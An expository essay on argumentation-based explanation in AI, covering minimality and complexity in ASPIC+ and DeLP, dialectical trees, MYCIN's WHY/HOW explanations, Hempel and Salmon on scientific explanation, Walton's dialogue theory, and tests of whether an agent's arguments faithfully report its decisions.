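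The ban gives the better answer here, since repeating p is no reason to believe it more. The repetition strengthened the argument only because of the ranking. Under the weakest-link principle, the circular argument would be no stronger than its first rule, so its attack would fail and the program would accept not-p with or without the ban.

Grooters and Prakken prove that ASPIC★ keeps its consistency and closure properties when it excludes circular arguments. With finitely many facts and defeasible rules, the exclusion also leaves each argument with only finitely many attackers, and a program can then build the grounded extension by Dung's method of repeated rounds. This also depends on the ban on chains of strict steps. Without that ban, a program could go from p to "p or q" directly, through "not not p", or through any longer series of double negations, which would give it infinitely many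 noncircular arguments for one conclusion.

### The cost of finding and checking

In classical propositional logic, a program needs 12 tests to check a finished argument with ten premises: one for consistency, one for entailment and ten for minimality, each with a different premise left out. With known methods, the time for each test may grow exponentially with the size of the formulas.

Finding an argument is harder. A store of 30 statements has more than a billion subsets, and checking whether even one of them is an argument for a given claim requires tests like those just described. Checking consistency is NP-complete, while deciding whether a store contains an argument for a claim is Σ₂ᵖ-complete, which complexity theorists believe is harder.

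This jump comes from the consistency condition, not from minimality. If contradictory supports were allowed, the program would only need to test once whether the whole store entails the claim. Requiring minimality never changes whether an argument exists, because any consistent set that entails a claim contains a minimal one.

Rule-based systems need much less computation as long as their rules concern particular statements, as the robot's do. A program can start from the facts, apply every rule whose conditions are met, and repeat until nothing new appears. With suitable bookkeeping, the time this takes grows only in proportion to the total length of the rules. If the program stores just the first rule that produced each statement, it also gets an argument without droppable parts and does no extra work, because every statement then has a single subargument.

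Checking an argument in DeLP is quick as well. The program chains the rules once to confirm that they yield the conclusion without a contradiction, then once more for each defeasible rule, with that rule left out. It does not need to remove several rules together, because removing more rules never restores a lost conclusion. An argument with 30 defeasible rules therefore takes 31 runs.

Finding a DeLP argument can still be hard, again because of consistency. Suppose we encode a logic puzzle with two defeasible rules for each yes-or-no question, one concluding "yes" and the other "no". Strict rules define which combinations of answers meet each requirement, and conclude "solved" once all the requirements are met. A consistent argument can use at most one rule from each pair, so finding an argument for "solved" means finding a solution. We can encode any question about consistency in propositional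 logic this way, so in the worst case finding a DeLP argument is as hard as testing classical consistency. Finding an ASPIC+ tree from the same rules remains easy.

A program that keeps only the first route to each statement may also miss the argument that would have survived the objections. Considering every route can take a lot of computation, even if all the arguments are minimal. If an argument passes through ten stages and two rules are available at each, there are 1,024 ways to choose the rules, and none of the resulting sets of rules contains another.

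The advantage of rule-based systems shrinks when the strict rules include every valid inference of classical logic. Each strict step then requires a separate test of classical entailment, and confirming that the step is minimal requires several more.

### Minimal does not mean small

All four conditions compare an argument with smaller versions of itself, and none limits its size. In another example from *Two forms of minimality in aspic+*, the facts are p and q and the rules are p ⇒ q and q ⇒ r. A program can derive r from p in two steps or from q in one. Neither argument has parts that can be dropped, because the two start from different premises, though the paper describes the shorter one as in some sense "more minimal".

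The gap can be far wider. Suppose a fact p0 yields two intermediate conclusions, which together yield p1:

- p0 ⇒ q0
- p0 ⇒ r0
- q0, r0 ⇒ p1

Three similar rules lead from p1 to p2, and the pattern repeats for ten rounds, up to p10. A chain of safety checks could have this structure, with each stage requiring an electrical test and a mechanical test before the next can begin.

The argument for p10 uses 30 rules. Removing any of them breaks the chain, and no two distinct subarguments share a conclusion, so the argument meets all four conditions. But when we write it out as a tree, p10 needs q9 and r9, and each of these needs its own copy of p9. Each copy of p9 needs two copies of p8. The number doubles in every round:

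| Rounds | Rules | Copies of p0 | Statements written in the tree |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 | 2 | 5 |
| 2 | 6 | 4 | 13 |
| 5 | 15 | 32 | 125 |
| 10 | 30 | 1,024 | 4,093 |
| 20 | 60 | 1,048,576 | 4,194,301 |

The argument itself is fine, but writing it as a tree is wasteful because the ten-round tree contains only 31 different statements. If we draw each statement once and let several lines lead to it, we get a graph with 31 nodes and 40 lines, and each further round adds three nodes and four lines.

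Drawing each shared part only once doesn't change the premises, rules, subarguments or possible attacks, but it makes the effect of an attack easier to see. If an opponent undercuts the rule from p0 to q0, the written-out tree of ten rounds loses its support for q0 in 512 places, while the graph loses it in one.

This merging is safe when an argument has no droppable parts, because every copy of a statement then has the same subargument beneath it and one node can stand for all of them. In the redundant argument about the aisle, the two copies of "passable" had different support. Merging them would produce a node with lines from both the map and the camera, and a reader could no longer tell which source supported which step.

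The graph can still be much larger than necessary. If we add the rule p0 ⇒ p10, the same conclusion has a one-step argument, but the 30-rule argument remains minimal in all four senses because it does not use the new rule. Finding the argument with the fewest rules requires comparing alternatives, and no known method does this quickly in every case.

Without that shortcut, even the graph has 30 rules for the reader to follow, in chains 20 steps long. Removing any of them would break the argument, so a shorter version can show only part of it. The derivation may also need rules that are irrelevant to what the reader wanted to know.

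## The view that the argument and its objections are the explanation

An agent that decides by weighing arguments first has to build those arguments and the objections to them. On one view, these are already the explanation of the decision, so the agent only has to show the winning argument, the objections it considered and the answers that defeated them. A reader who doubts the decision can then find the step that seems wrong and dispute it while accepting the rest. For example, someone who thinks the warehouse robot should stay out of the aisle may disagree that the parcel is urgent, that the aisle is passable, or that these two conditions are reason enough to enter.

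### MYCIN's chains of rules

Programs printed their reasoning in this way before formal argumentation existed. MYCIN, an expert system that Edward Shortliffe and others developed at Stanford in the 1970s, advised doctors on bacterial infections and antibiotics. It had several hundred if-then rules and worked backwards from a hypothesis to the facts that would support it, asking the doctor for any it lacked. If the doctor answered a question by typing WHY, MYCIN displayed the rule it was trying to apply. Typing WHY again displayed the rule that needed the first rule's conclusion. Typing HOW displayed the rules that had led to a conclusion, and the doctor could then ask how MYCIN had established their conditions.

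In an argument's tree, WHY moves towards the root and HOW towards the leaves. If the robot had these commands, an engineer who asked how it concluded "enter" would see d2, the rule that needs "passable" and "urgent". An engineer who asked how it concluded "passable" would see d1 and the map.

These answers are correct, but they leave out the damp reading from the floor sensor. An engineer who knows about the reading can't tell whether the robot overlooked it, which would be a fault, or had a reason to set it aside, which might be good judgement. MYCIN did consider evidence against a hypothesis, but it combined the evidence on both sides into a number called a certainty factor. A chain of rules with a number attached still doesn't show which objections a program considered or how it answered them.

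### How DeLP builds a tree of objections

DeLP's dialectical trees contain this missing information. When a user asks about a statement, the program puts an argument for it at the root and builds the tree downwards. It compares each counterargument with the subargument that it contradicts, and García and Simari distinguish three results:

- If the counterargument is stronger, it is a proper defeater.
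- If neither is stronger, it is a blocking defeater.
- If the counterargument is weaker, it is not a defeater and stays out of the tree.

They call a path down from the root an argumentation line. The first, third and fifth arguments in a line support the root's conclusion, and those in between oppose it. Every line must meet four conditions:

1. It is finite.
2. The supporting arguments do not lead to a contradiction when combined with one another and with the certain facts and strict rules. The same holds for the opposing arguments.
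3. No argument is a subargument of one that appears earlier in the line.
4. Only a proper defeater may answer a blocking defeater.

The second condition prevents either side from relying on claims that contradict each other. García and Simari give an example in which a program without this condition would accept both a statement and its negation.

They explain the fourth condition with Hobbes, who is a tiger, a baby and a pet. Tigers are usually dangerous, but babies and pets usually are not. Suppose the program builds an argument that Hobbes is not dangerous because he is a baby. The argument that he is dangerous because he is a tiger blocks it, since neither is stronger. If a similar argument from his being a pet could block the tiger argument, the program would conclude that Hobbes is not dangerous merely because it had two arguments for that conclusion and one against. The fourth condition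 rules out this reply, so the program leaves the question undecided.

Once the tree is complete, the program marks it from the bottom up. Every leaf is undefeated. An argument higher up is defeated if at least one of the arguments directly below it is undefeated, and otherwise it is undefeated. One of García and Simari's examples has seven arguments:

```
A                  defeated
├── B1             undefeated
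├── B2             defeated
│   ├── C1         defeated
│   │   └── D1     undefeated
│   └── C2         undefeated
└── B3             undefeated
```

D1 defeats C1, but C2 is unanswered and still defeats B2. B1 and B3 are also unanswered, so they defeat the root. The program could have stopped after finding B1, since one unanswered objection is enough to reject the root. To accept the root, it would have had to find an answer to every objection.

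The answer to the user's question is "yes" if some argument for the statement is undefeated at the root of its own tree, and "no" if some argument for the statement's negation is. The answer is "undecided" if neither is true, and "unknown" if the statement is not in the program's language.

### The robot's tree

For DeLP, the robot needs the rewritten version of its rule about the faulty sensor:

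- d5′: damp reading, sensor faulty ⇒ not wet

The other rules stay the same, and the four facts are certain. The program starts from {d1, d2}, the argument for "enter", and finds that {d3, d4} contradicts it at "passable". Neither {d3, d4} nor the subargument {d1} is more specific, because one relies on the sensor and the other on the map. {d3, d4} is therefore a blocking defeater.

Only a proper defeater may answer it, which rules out {d1}. The argument {d5′} contradicts "wet", which {d3, d4} derives along the way from d3. Both d3 and d5′ use the damp reading, but d5′ also uses the log entry, so {d5′} is more specific than {d3} and is a proper defeater. The argument {d3} contradicts {d5′} in return, but it is weaker and therefore stays out of the tree. The line ends there:

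```
enter  {d1, d2}                  undefeated
 └── not passable  {d3, d4}      defeated     (attacks "passable")
      └── not wet  {d5′}         undefeated   (attacks "wet")
```

From this tree, the engineer can see that the robot considered the damp reading and set it aside because of the log entry.

The engineer can also see that the robot now believes the floor is not wet, which is a mistake because a broken sensor is no evidence of a dry floor. The mistake comes from rewriting the rule, since the original undercut left open whether the floor was wet. García and Simari describe an extension of DeLP that could avoid it, in which a rule may have a condition that holds unless the program has an undefeated argument against it. The programmer could drop d5′ and let d3 conclude "wet" from a damp reading unless the sensor is faulty. The log entry would then defeat the argument for "wet" without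 supporting "not wet".

Readers can also use the tree to add objections of their own. Suppose a worker reports pallets in the aisle, and the programmer adds this fact and another rule:

- d9: pallets reported ⇒ not passable

The new argument attacks the root at "passable" and has no proper defeater. It adds a second branch to the tree and defeats the root, so the answer about entering changes from "yes" to "undecided". The sensor branch stays the same, so the engineer can see that the worker's report alone changed the answer.

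But nothing can attack a fact in DeLP, so an engineer who knows that someone has repaired the sensor can't argue against the log entry. The programmer would have to delete the entry or make it defeasible.

### Trees for a claim and its contrary

*Formalizing dialectical explanation support for argument-based reasoning in knowledge-based systems* (García, Chesñevar and colleagues, 2013) defines an explanation as the dialectical trees for a claim together with those for its contrary. Each side may have several trees, because a program can have several arguments for the same statement.

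A tree for the claim alone can be ambiguous. Suppose the log entry is missing and the engineer asks whether the aisle is passable. The argument from the map is defeated, which might mean that the robot thinks the aisle is blocked. The tree for "not passable" shows that this isn't so, because the argument from the sensor is defeated too. The robot's answers to two questions show the possible combinations:

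| Question | Log entry | Argument for the claim | Argument for its contrary | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Is the aisle passable? | present | undefeated | defeated | yes |
| Is the aisle passable? | missing | defeated | defeated | undecided |
| Is the floor wet? | present | defeated | undefeated | no |
| Is the floor wet? | missing | undefeated | none | yes |

The robot answers "yes" in both the first and last rows, but for different reasons. In the first, the claim was disputed but held up, while in the last the robot found no objections, which may only mean that it knows very little about the floor.

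This definition makes it harder to claim that the agent already has its explanation when it decides, because DeLP stops searching once it has an answer. If the first argument for "passable" survives, the program doesn't need to build a tree for "not passable" or examine other arguments for "passable". An explanation that includes all the trees on both sides can therefore take more computation than the decision did.

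### What a record of attacks leaves out

Dung's method determines which arguments to accept using only the attacks between them. A program could therefore save space by recording just those attacks, without the arguments' rules and subarguments. *Abstract Argumentation with Subargument Relations* (Liao, 2026) shows that such a record can lose part of the justification even though it yields the same accepted arguments.

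Liao's main example has an argument *a* and five others, b1 to b5. Each of the five is a subargument of the next, so b5 contains the other four. The argument *a* directly attacks b1, and b5 attacks *a*. Because b1 is part of every later argument, the attack on b1 also counts as an attack on b2 to b5. A record of attacks alone would list *a* as attacking all five and b5 as attacking *a*. It would not show that *a* directly attacks only b1, or that b5 depends on b3.

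A different structure produces the same record. Suppose b2, b3, b4 and b5 each contain b1 but do not contain one another. The attack on b1 still reaches all five, and b5 still attacks *a*. In both cases the grounded extension is empty, and there are two preferred extensions, one containing only *a* and the other containing b1 to b5.

Liao defines a justification of an accepted argument as a set of accepted arguments that includes all its subarguments and answers every attack on them. If an argument is in the set, its own subarguments must be there too. In the extension that contains b5, the smallest justification of b5 differs between the two structures:

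| | Each argument contains the previous one | Each later argument contains only b1 |
|---|---|---|
| Recorded attacks | *a* on b1 to b5, b5 on *a* | *a* on b1 to b5, b5 on *a* |
| Smallest justification of b5 | b1, b2, b3, b4, b5 | b1, b5 |
| Effect of an unanswered objection to b3 | b3, b4 and b5 fall, so *a* is accepted | b3 falls, and *a* and b5 remain deadlocked |

The last row matters most to a reader who wants to object. It shows that the same objection to b3 settles the dispute in one case but not in the other, and nobody could predict this from the original record of attacks.

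Liao proves that dropping the subarguments never changes the extensions, but also that no method using only the attacks can always give the right justification. A related proof sketch wrongly states that b3 takes part in no attack after the structure is dropped, since *a* attacks it by Liao's own definition. The result still holds because b3 attacks nothing, so no path of attacks leads from it to b4 or b5.

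The result about justifications depends on requiring a justification to include every subargument. Someone who thinks an explanation can omit some subarguments could reject that requirement. But an objection to b3 has the same effect however we define a justification. A dialectical tree therefore needs to show the rules inside each argument and which part of it each attack targets, as the robot's tree does.

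### Whether readers can follow the tree

AnneMarie Borg and Floris Bex prefer to explain a conclusion with a small selection of arguments, and they object that readers would first have to understand dialectical trees. Similarly, Ho and Schlobach (2025), in *Dialogue-Based Explanations for Logical Reasoning Using Structured Argumentation*, consider an earlier approach that used such trees impractical for non-experts.

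Understanding a tree involves more than reading it from top to bottom. García and Simari give an example about whether Nixon has a gun. He lives in Chicago, where people usually have guns, although pacifists there usually do not. As before, he may be a pacifist because he is a Quaker, or not a pacifist because he is a Republican, and neither argument is stronger. DeLP builds this tree:

```
has a gun, because he lives in Chicago            undefeated
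 └── has no gun, because he is also a pacifist    defeated
      └── not a pacifist, being a Republican      undefeated
```

The program is undecided about whether Nixon is a pacifist, but a reader would naturally take this tree to mean that it concludes he is not. The program has the opposing argument about Quakers, but the fourth condition keeps that argument out of the line because a blocking defeater may not follow another blocking defeater. Someone who doesn't know this condition will misread the tree, even though each step is easy to understand.

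García and Simari regard the verdict as an advantage, because uncertainty about Nixon's pacifism does not spread to the question of the gun. In their comparison of DeLP with ASPIC+, García and colleagues acknowledge that some of DeLP's verdicts are arguably counterintuitive, and they propose a variant using the grounded extension that would leave the question of the gun open. DeLP's developers have also revised the conditions on argumentation lines since 2004, so the reader of a tree may need to know which version the program used.

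Supporters of argument trees can reply that explanations have different readers. The engineer who maintains the robot can learn the conditions once and use them for every decision, but a customer who asks why a parcel is late has little reason to learn them.

A program can also remove much of a tree and still show the reason for its verdict. Suppose every argument has three defeaters, down to the fourth level below the root. The full tree has 121 arguments, and marking it from the bottom up leaves the root undefeated. The program must keep every objection to a supporting argument, but only one successful answer to each objection. That leaves 25 arguments: the root, three objections, three answers, nine objections to those answers, and nine final answers. That is still a lot to read at once, and each argument has its own inner tree.

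### Revealing the tree through dialogue

A program can instead show the tree piece by piece. The engineer might first ask why the robot entered and see d2, then ask about "passable" and see d1 and the map, as in MYCIN. If the engineer then asked about the damp reading, the robot would show the sensor-based argument and the log entry that defeats it. This combines MYCIN's commands with the objections that its chains left out. *Formalizing and Studying Dialectical Explanations*, a thesis on answering questions from contradictory databases, similarly distinguishes explanations that present a set of arguments all at once from those that take the form of a dialogue with the user.

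An engineer who didn't know about the damp reading would have no reason to ask about it. Ho and Schlobach's method avoids this problem by generating both sides of the dialogue. A proponent defends the answer to the user's question, and an opponent raises every objection it can find. The dialogue also shows the inferences within each argument, whereas some earlier dialogue models exchange only whole arguments.

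Their example concerns Victor, who works at a university. In the database, he teaches a graduate course called KR and is both teacher and teaching assistant of an undergraduate course called KD. Anyone who teaches a course is a lecturer, anyone who teaches a graduate course is a full professor, and full professors are researchers. Teaching assistants can be neither lecturers nor researchers, so the database is contradictory.

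A user asks whether Victor is a researcher. The proponent argues that Victor is, because he teaches KR and so must be a full professor. The opponent replies that Victor is a teaching assistant for KD, so he can't be a researcher. The proponent answers that Victor also teaches KD, which makes him a lecturer, so he can't be a teaching assistant. The opponent has no further argument and concedes.

Ho and Schlobach compare this with existing methods that explain the answer with sets of facts. Such a method would list the facts about KR as the reason to think Victor is a researcher, and his post as a teaching assistant as the reason to doubt it. It would not show how teaching KR makes him a researcher, and it would leave out that he teaches KD, which the proponent uses to answer the objection.

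The program answers only that Victor is *possibly* a researcher, even though the opponent concedes. Ho and Schlobach point out that the opponent could defend the contrary claim, that Victor is a teaching assistant, in the same way. Their method lets an argument reply to another of equal strength, as a credulous reasoner does, so either side can win when it speaks first. DeLP's fourth condition would not allow the proponent's last reply unless it was stronger than the argument it replied to. To understand why the answer is only "possibly", the user would also need to see the dialogue in which the other side wins. García, Chesñevar and colleagues similarly include the trees for the contrary claim.

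## The view that a good argument can fail to explain

Philosophers of science also once treated arguments as explanations. In 1948 Carl Hempel and Paul Oppenheim proposed that scientists explain an event by deriving a description of it from laws and particular facts. Their proposal shaped the debate for decades, and the standard counterexamples to it also apply to the arguments of a rule-based program.

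### Explaining by deriving

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *20th Century Theories of Scientific Explanation* sets out Hempel's conditions for explaining an event. The description of the event must follow logically from true premises, including at least one law of nature without which the derivation would fail. For example, a crystal of rock salt turns a flame yellow because it is a sodium salt and all sodium salts turn flames yellow. The derivation shows that the yellow flame was to be expected, and for Hempel this is how we understand why it occurred.

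Hempel later extended the account to statistical laws. In his example, John Jones recovered quickly from a streptococcus infection because he took penicillin, and most such infections clear up quickly with penicillin. In argumentation terms, the flame example needs a strict rule, while the recovery needs a defeasible one. Defeasible rules can produce conflicting arguments. If Jones has a strain that resists penicillin, an equally strong argument from true premises supports the conclusion that he will not recover quickly. To deal with such cases, Hempel required that an explanation use the most specific information available, much as DeLP prefers the more specific argument.

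### The hexed salt

Salmon (1971), in *Statistical Explanation*, objected that an argument can meet all these conditions and explain nothing. One of his examples is the argument that a man got over his cold in a week because he took vitamin C, and nearly everyone who takes it recovers that quickly. This doesn't explain his recovery, because people who don't take vitamin C recover just as quickly. Salmon had thought that only statistical explanations could fail in this way, until Henry Kyburg gave him a deductive example. In Kyburg's example, a sample of table salt dissolves in water because someone has cast a dissolving spell on it, and all salt under such a spell dissolves in water. The spell explains nothing, because table salt dissolves in water without it.

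Minimality is supposed to remove whatever an argument does not need, so the hex is a good test of it. Suppose a program knows that a sample is salt, that it is hexed and that it is in water. It has two rules:

- h1: salt, hexed, in water ⇒ dissolves
- h2: salt, in water ⇒ dissolves

The rule h1 applies only if all three facts are present, so no part of the argument from h1 can be dropped. In DeLP the two arguments are {h1} and {h2}, and both are minimal because neither set contains the other. Both are also minimal if we follow Besnard and Hunter and write the two generalisations as premises, because each support then contains a generalisation that the other lacks. Minimality can remove a premise that no rule uses, but it doesn't remove the hex, because the hex is one of h1's conditions.

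Some stricter conditions do catch the hex. If both rules were strict, Grooters and Prakken's condition on strict steps would exclude h1, because h2 reaches the same conclusion from fewer conditions. This only works if the programmer has supplied h2 as well. For defeasible rules, we could exclude any argument whose conclusion follows from fewer premises by some other rule. But that condition also threw out the good argument about the floodlit aisle, which has exactly the same form:

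| Shorter rule | Longer rule | Effect of the extra condition |
|---|---|---|
| reported clear ⇒ passable | reported clear, floodlit ⇒ passable | makes the conclusion more reliable |
| salt, in water ⇒ dissolves | salt, hexed, in water ⇒ dissolves | none |

So no test that looks only at the form of the rules can keep the floodlights and remove the hex. We have to know whether the extra condition changes how often the conclusion holds, which is roughly the test that Salmon proposed. A condition C is statistically relevant to an outcome B within a group A if

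P(B | A and C) ≠ P(B | A)

If all salt dissolves in water, the probability that it dissolves is 1 with or without the hex, so the hex is irrelevant. Floodlights are relevant if they raise the share of reports that are correct. Relevance can depend on the group. Birth control pills affect whether a woman becomes pregnant, but not whether a man does. A program could run this test on its own rules if it had records of past cases, but not with the rules alone.

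Salmon later wrote that irrelevancies are "harmless in arguments but fatal in explanations", as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports. They do seem harmless in arguments that support beliefs, since the salt does dissolve, but they are not harmless in arguments that support actions. In another of Salmon's examples, taken from Chinese folklore, people bang pots and pans during a lunar eclipse to bring back the moon, and the moon always reappears. Suppose an agent's goal is for the moon to reappear, and it has the rule "eclipse, make noise ⇒ moon reappears". On Amgoud's account of decisions, the agent then has an argument for making noise. The rule has no exceptions and nothing attacks the argument, so the agent has an undefeated reason to bang pots at every eclipse.

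Conversely, a good explanation may correspond to no good argument. Salmon's 1989 survey discusses Michael Scriven's example of paresis, a late form of syphilis. Only people with untreated syphilis develop it, but only about a quarter of them do. A sensible defeasible rule would therefore lead from untreated syphilis to "no paresis". When a patient does develop paresis, the untreated syphilis explains it, even though the program's argument would have supported the opposite conclusion.

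### The flagpole and its shadow

A premise can be statistically relevant and still fail to explain. When a barometer falls sharply, a storm becomes more likely, but the barometer does not explain the storm, because atmospheric conditions cause both. The best-known example of this kind is Sylvain Bromberger's flagpole. When the sun is 45° above the horizon, a pole on level ground casts a shadow as long as the pole is high. This gives a program two strict rules:

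- f1: pole 10 metres high, sun at 45° → shadow 10 metres long
- f2: shadow 10 metres long, sun at 45° → pole 10 metres high

Each rule yields a consistent argument with no unnecessary parts, but only the first argument, from the pole to its shadow, explains its conclusion. Salmon thinks this is because the pole causes the shadow, not the other way around.

Argumentation systems are designed to produce backward arguments. With the transposed rule "passable → barrier not down", the warehouse robot can correctly infer from a passable aisle that the barrier is not down, but the aisle being passable doesn't explain why the barrier is up. Transposed rules protect the robot from contradictions, but they also give it more arguments like the one from the shadow.

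Someone who thinks that arguments explain decisions can reply that these examples concern a different question. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that Hempel's model and its rivals were about why things happen, and that their creators never meant them to cover explaining a decision by justifying it. Suppose a robot measures the shadow and works out the height of the pole. The shadow doesn't explain why the pole is 10 metres high, since that was up to whoever built it, but it does explain why the robot *believes* that the pole is 10 metres high, provided the robot did reason from it. Similarly, the map can explain why the robot entered the aisle, even though the map did nothing to clear it.

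In law, too, people often want the reasons for a decision so they can dispute it. Prajescu and Confalonieri (2025) argue for argumentation partly for this reason in *Argumentation-Based Explainability for Legal AI*. They point out that European data protection law requires "meaningful information about the logic involved" in automated decisions, and that people can hardly challenge an outcome they do not understand.

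The reply is convincing for the flagpole but less so for the salt. A program with both h1 and h2 would conclude that the salt will dissolve even if nobody had hexed it. Giving only the argument from h1 would therefore mislead the reader about the program's belief as well as about the salt. Adding the argument from h2 would correct this by showing that the belief did not depend on the hex.

Users also sometimes want to know the cause in the world, especially when they intend to change something. The robot infers from a damp reading that the floor is wet, which is an inference from effect to cause. An engineer needs to know only this to understand why the robot stayed out, but a cleaner who wants the floor to stay dry has to find out about the leaking pipe, which the argument does not mention. If the cleaner acted on the argument and disconnected the sensor, the robot would lose its reason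 to think the floor was wet, but the puddle would still be there.

### Doubted claims and accepted ones

The word "because" can introduce either an argument or an explanation. "The floor is wet because the sensor reads damp" gives a reason to believe that the floor is wet. "The floor is wet because a pipe is leaking" gives a cause, normally to a listener who already believes that the floor is wet. Douglas Walton, a philosopher who studied argument as a form of dialogue, based his account of explanation on this difference. In his account, people argue for a claim when somebody doubts it, and explain it when the other person accepts it but does not understand it. Walton (2004), in *A new dialectical theory of explanation*, defines a successful explanation as one that transfers understanding to the person who asked.

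On this definition, a program cannot tell whether a tree explains a decision by inspecting the tree alone. It also needs information about what the user accepts and what puzzles them, and its estimate of these can be wrong, as a person's can. Gregory Randolph Mayes similarly distinguishes disputed from accepted conclusions. *Reasons Why Arguments and Explanations are Different* reports his view that the distinction depends on whether the *speaker* takes the conclusion to be in dispute. The same work allows that one passage can be both an argument and an explanation.

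Questions about decisions are especially easy to misread. When an engineer asks why the robot entered the aisle, nobody doubts that it did. The engineer may doubt that entering was right, in which case the robot has to argue for "enter" and answer objections, or may simply want to know what led to the decision. The robot could show the same tree in both cases, but different follow-up questions would matter. An engineer who doubts the decision needs to know whether the map is reliable, while one who only wants to know what led to it needs to know just that the robot relied on the map.

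Bex and Walton (2011), in *Combining Explanation and Argumentation in Dialogue*, distinguish argument from explanation by what the speaker is using the words to do, since the same words may serve as either. The question "Why?", for example, can challenge a claim or ask for an explanation of something odd. A dialogue system can track which one the user has asked for and respond accordingly.

Arguing and explaining also depend on each other. Suppose the robot explains the wet floor by a leaking pipe, and the engineer doubts that there is a leak. The robot then needs an argument for the leak, perhaps from a drop in water pressure. Floris Bex and others have developed hybrid models that combine the two, mainly for reasoning about criminal evidence. In these models, a causal story explains what happened, and arguments based on the evidence support or attack parts of the story. In the robot's case,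 the leaking pipe would be part of the story, and the sensor would provide evidence.

In *A dialogue system specification for explanation*, Walton (2011) also suggests shifting the conversation to an examination after an explanation, to test whether the questioner now understands. The robot could ask the engineer what it would have done without the log entry about the faulty sensor. Someone who had seen only the tree for "enter" would probably get this wrong.

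### Why the rules are right

A user who asks only about the agent's reasons may still want more than the rules it applied. William Clancey discovered this when he built GUIDON, a program that used MYCIN's rules to tutor medical students. The rules left out much of what the students needed. Clancey (1983), in *Extensions to Rules for Explanation and Tutoring*, points out that MYCIN could answer WHY only by naming rules and goals. It could not explain why a rule was correct or why it tried one rule before another.

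His best-known example is a rule against prescribing the antibiotic tetracycline to children under eight, because the drug binds to growing bone and permanently discolours the teeth. MYCIN could give the right advice with no record of this reason, but a doctor needs to know it to judge when to break the rule. If the infection could kill the child and no other drug would work, saving the child matters more than preventing stained teeth.

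The order of MYCIN's questions was just as hard to explain. MYCIN tried the rules for a given goal in numerical order, which was the order in which people had entered them. A student who asked why the program asked about alcoholism before steroids might therefore learn only that one rule had a lower number. Elsewhere the order was deliberate, but nothing in the rules marked it as such. For example, MYCIN established that a patient had meningitis before asking whether it was bacterial, because the rule writers had arranged the conditions of the rules that way.

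An argument's tree likewise records which conclusions rest on which others, but not the order in which the program looked for them. The order doesn't affect the grounded extension once the program has built every argument, but it matters if the program has to ask a patient for facts or stops at the first argument that survives.

Clancey also found conditions that resemble the hex. One rule links alcoholism to certain causes of bacterial meningitis, but applies only if the patient is over 17. Age is not part of the medical reason. The people who wrote the rule assumed that children are not alcoholics, and added the condition to keep the program from asking about alcoholism in children. Minimality would keep the condition, because the rule cannot apply without it. To explain such rules, Clancey wrote a demonstration program that first removed the conditions that only screened out pointless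 questions or set the context. This left a single condition in the vast majority of the rules, which the program linked to a general account of how bacteria enter the body, spread and multiply. The method is a practical way to handle irrelevant conditions, but somebody has to label the role of each condition first.

One remedy is to store a justification with every rule. This could address a similar complaint by *Wallis and Shortliffe*, that MYCIN's rules often omit causal mechanisms which experts know but novices may need. Deciding what the justification should contain is harder. The explanation of the tetracycline rule could go on into the chemistry of how the drug binds to bone, and Clancey sees no natural place to stop. He thinks people are satisfied once an explanation reaches something familiar, so few will ask why black teeth are undesirable.

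A satisfying justification can also be false. Medical students learned that low glucose in the spinal fluid points to bacterial meningitis because "bacteria eat glucose". Research has discredited this explanation, although the sign is still useful and the phrase helps students remember it. In *Notes on "Epistemology of a Rule-based Expert System"*, Clancey (1993) came to see stored justifications as accounts written after the fact that help later readers interpret and improve a rule, rather than as objective documentation of why the rule is correct.

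Another remedy is to have the program include arguments for its rules, so that users can dispute the justification as well. The tetracycline rule could become a chain in which giving the drug to a young child usually leads to deposits in growing bone, which usually lead to stained teeth. The program would then have an argument against prescribing the drug, which it could compare with the argument that the drug will save the child's life. The original rule did not allow that comparison, because it left out the harm the doctor was trying to avoid.

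The new rules need support too, so adding them only moves the question to rules that the user may be readier to accept. Longer chains can also make a program worse at its job. Clancey found that doctors usually go straight from the evidence to a diagnosis, partly because they cannot observe many of the causal steps in between. A program that had to establish each step might never reach a conclusion. It could use the short rules for deciding and the long ones for explaining, but then its explanation would include steps that it never took.

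## Whether the argument reports how the agent decided

Clancey found that MYCIN's rules left out the reasons behind them. An agent's argument can also give reasons that had no part in the decision. An explanation is faithful if it reports the process that produced the decision, and arguments make an agent transparent only if they are faithful.

Suppose two warehouse robots enter the same aisle and print the same tree, which starts from the map and the urgent parcel and concludes "enter". The first robot built that tree, found that it survived the objections, and drove in for that reason. In the second, a neural network chose to enter, and a separate program then searched for an argument that ended in "enter". Both trees may be consistent, minimal and persuasive. But if the map is wrong, correcting it will keep the first robot out of the aisle, while the second may still drive in.

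Real systems usually fall between these two. The arguments determine one step of the decision and something else determines the rest, so an engineer has to find out which step depends on the arguments.

### Removing a premise

One direct test is to remove a premise that is necessary in the tree and see whether the decision changes. The engineer first works out from the arguments what the agent should do without the premise, then removes only that premise from the agent's input and runs the agent again.

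The prediction has to come from all the arguments, not only the winning one. In the example of the engine with three switches, removing the rule about the fuel pump should change nothing, because another argument reaches the same conclusion without it. The warehouse robot has no second argument for "passable", so if someone deletes the map entry and the robot still enters, something outside the tree made it enter. Similarly, if changing the colour of the parcel's label changes the decision, and no argument mentions labels, the tree has left out something the robot used.

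To test the agent, the engineer has to remove the information from the agent's input, because removing a node from the printed tree and recalculating the result tests only the calculation. Even then, an unchanged decision can wrongly suggest that the agent doesn't use the information, because a neural network might reconstruct the missing map entry from records of other robots' journeys.

Language models complicate the test further because they may answer the same question differently each time. Suppose a model accepts a claim in 90 of 100 runs with a premise and in 70 of 100 without it. The premise clearly matters, but if the engineer compared only one run with it and one without, the two answers would agree about two times in three, so the test needs many runs. Even then, an agent that passes has only behaved as the tree predicts in the cases the engineer tried, and an agent that decides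 by a different process might do the same.

### Agents that decide by arguing

The rAIson platform comes closest to the robot that acts on its own tree. Moraitis, Spanoudakis and Kakas (2026), in *RAISON*, describe it as a tool for building decision-making agents without writing code. A developer answers questions in ordinary language about which option is preferable in which situation, and rAIson turns the answers into rules for GORGIAS, an argumentation program. Their example is an agent that negotiates a salary. In the notation used so far, its rules are:

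- r1: offer above expected salary ⇒ accept
- r2: offer low ⇒ refuse
- r3: offer close to expected salary ⇒ refuse
- r4: offer close to expected salary ⇒ accept
- p1: prefer r3 to r4
- p2: planned rises take the salary well above expectations within two years ⇒ prefer r4 to r3
- c1: prefer p2 to p1

If the offer is close to the expected salary, r3 and r4 conflict, p1 favours r3, and the agent refuses. If the employer also plans large rises, p2 applies and conflicts with p1, but the last rule favours p2, so the agent accepts. GORGIAS then explains the decision by tracing the arguments and preferences it used and the data supporting them.

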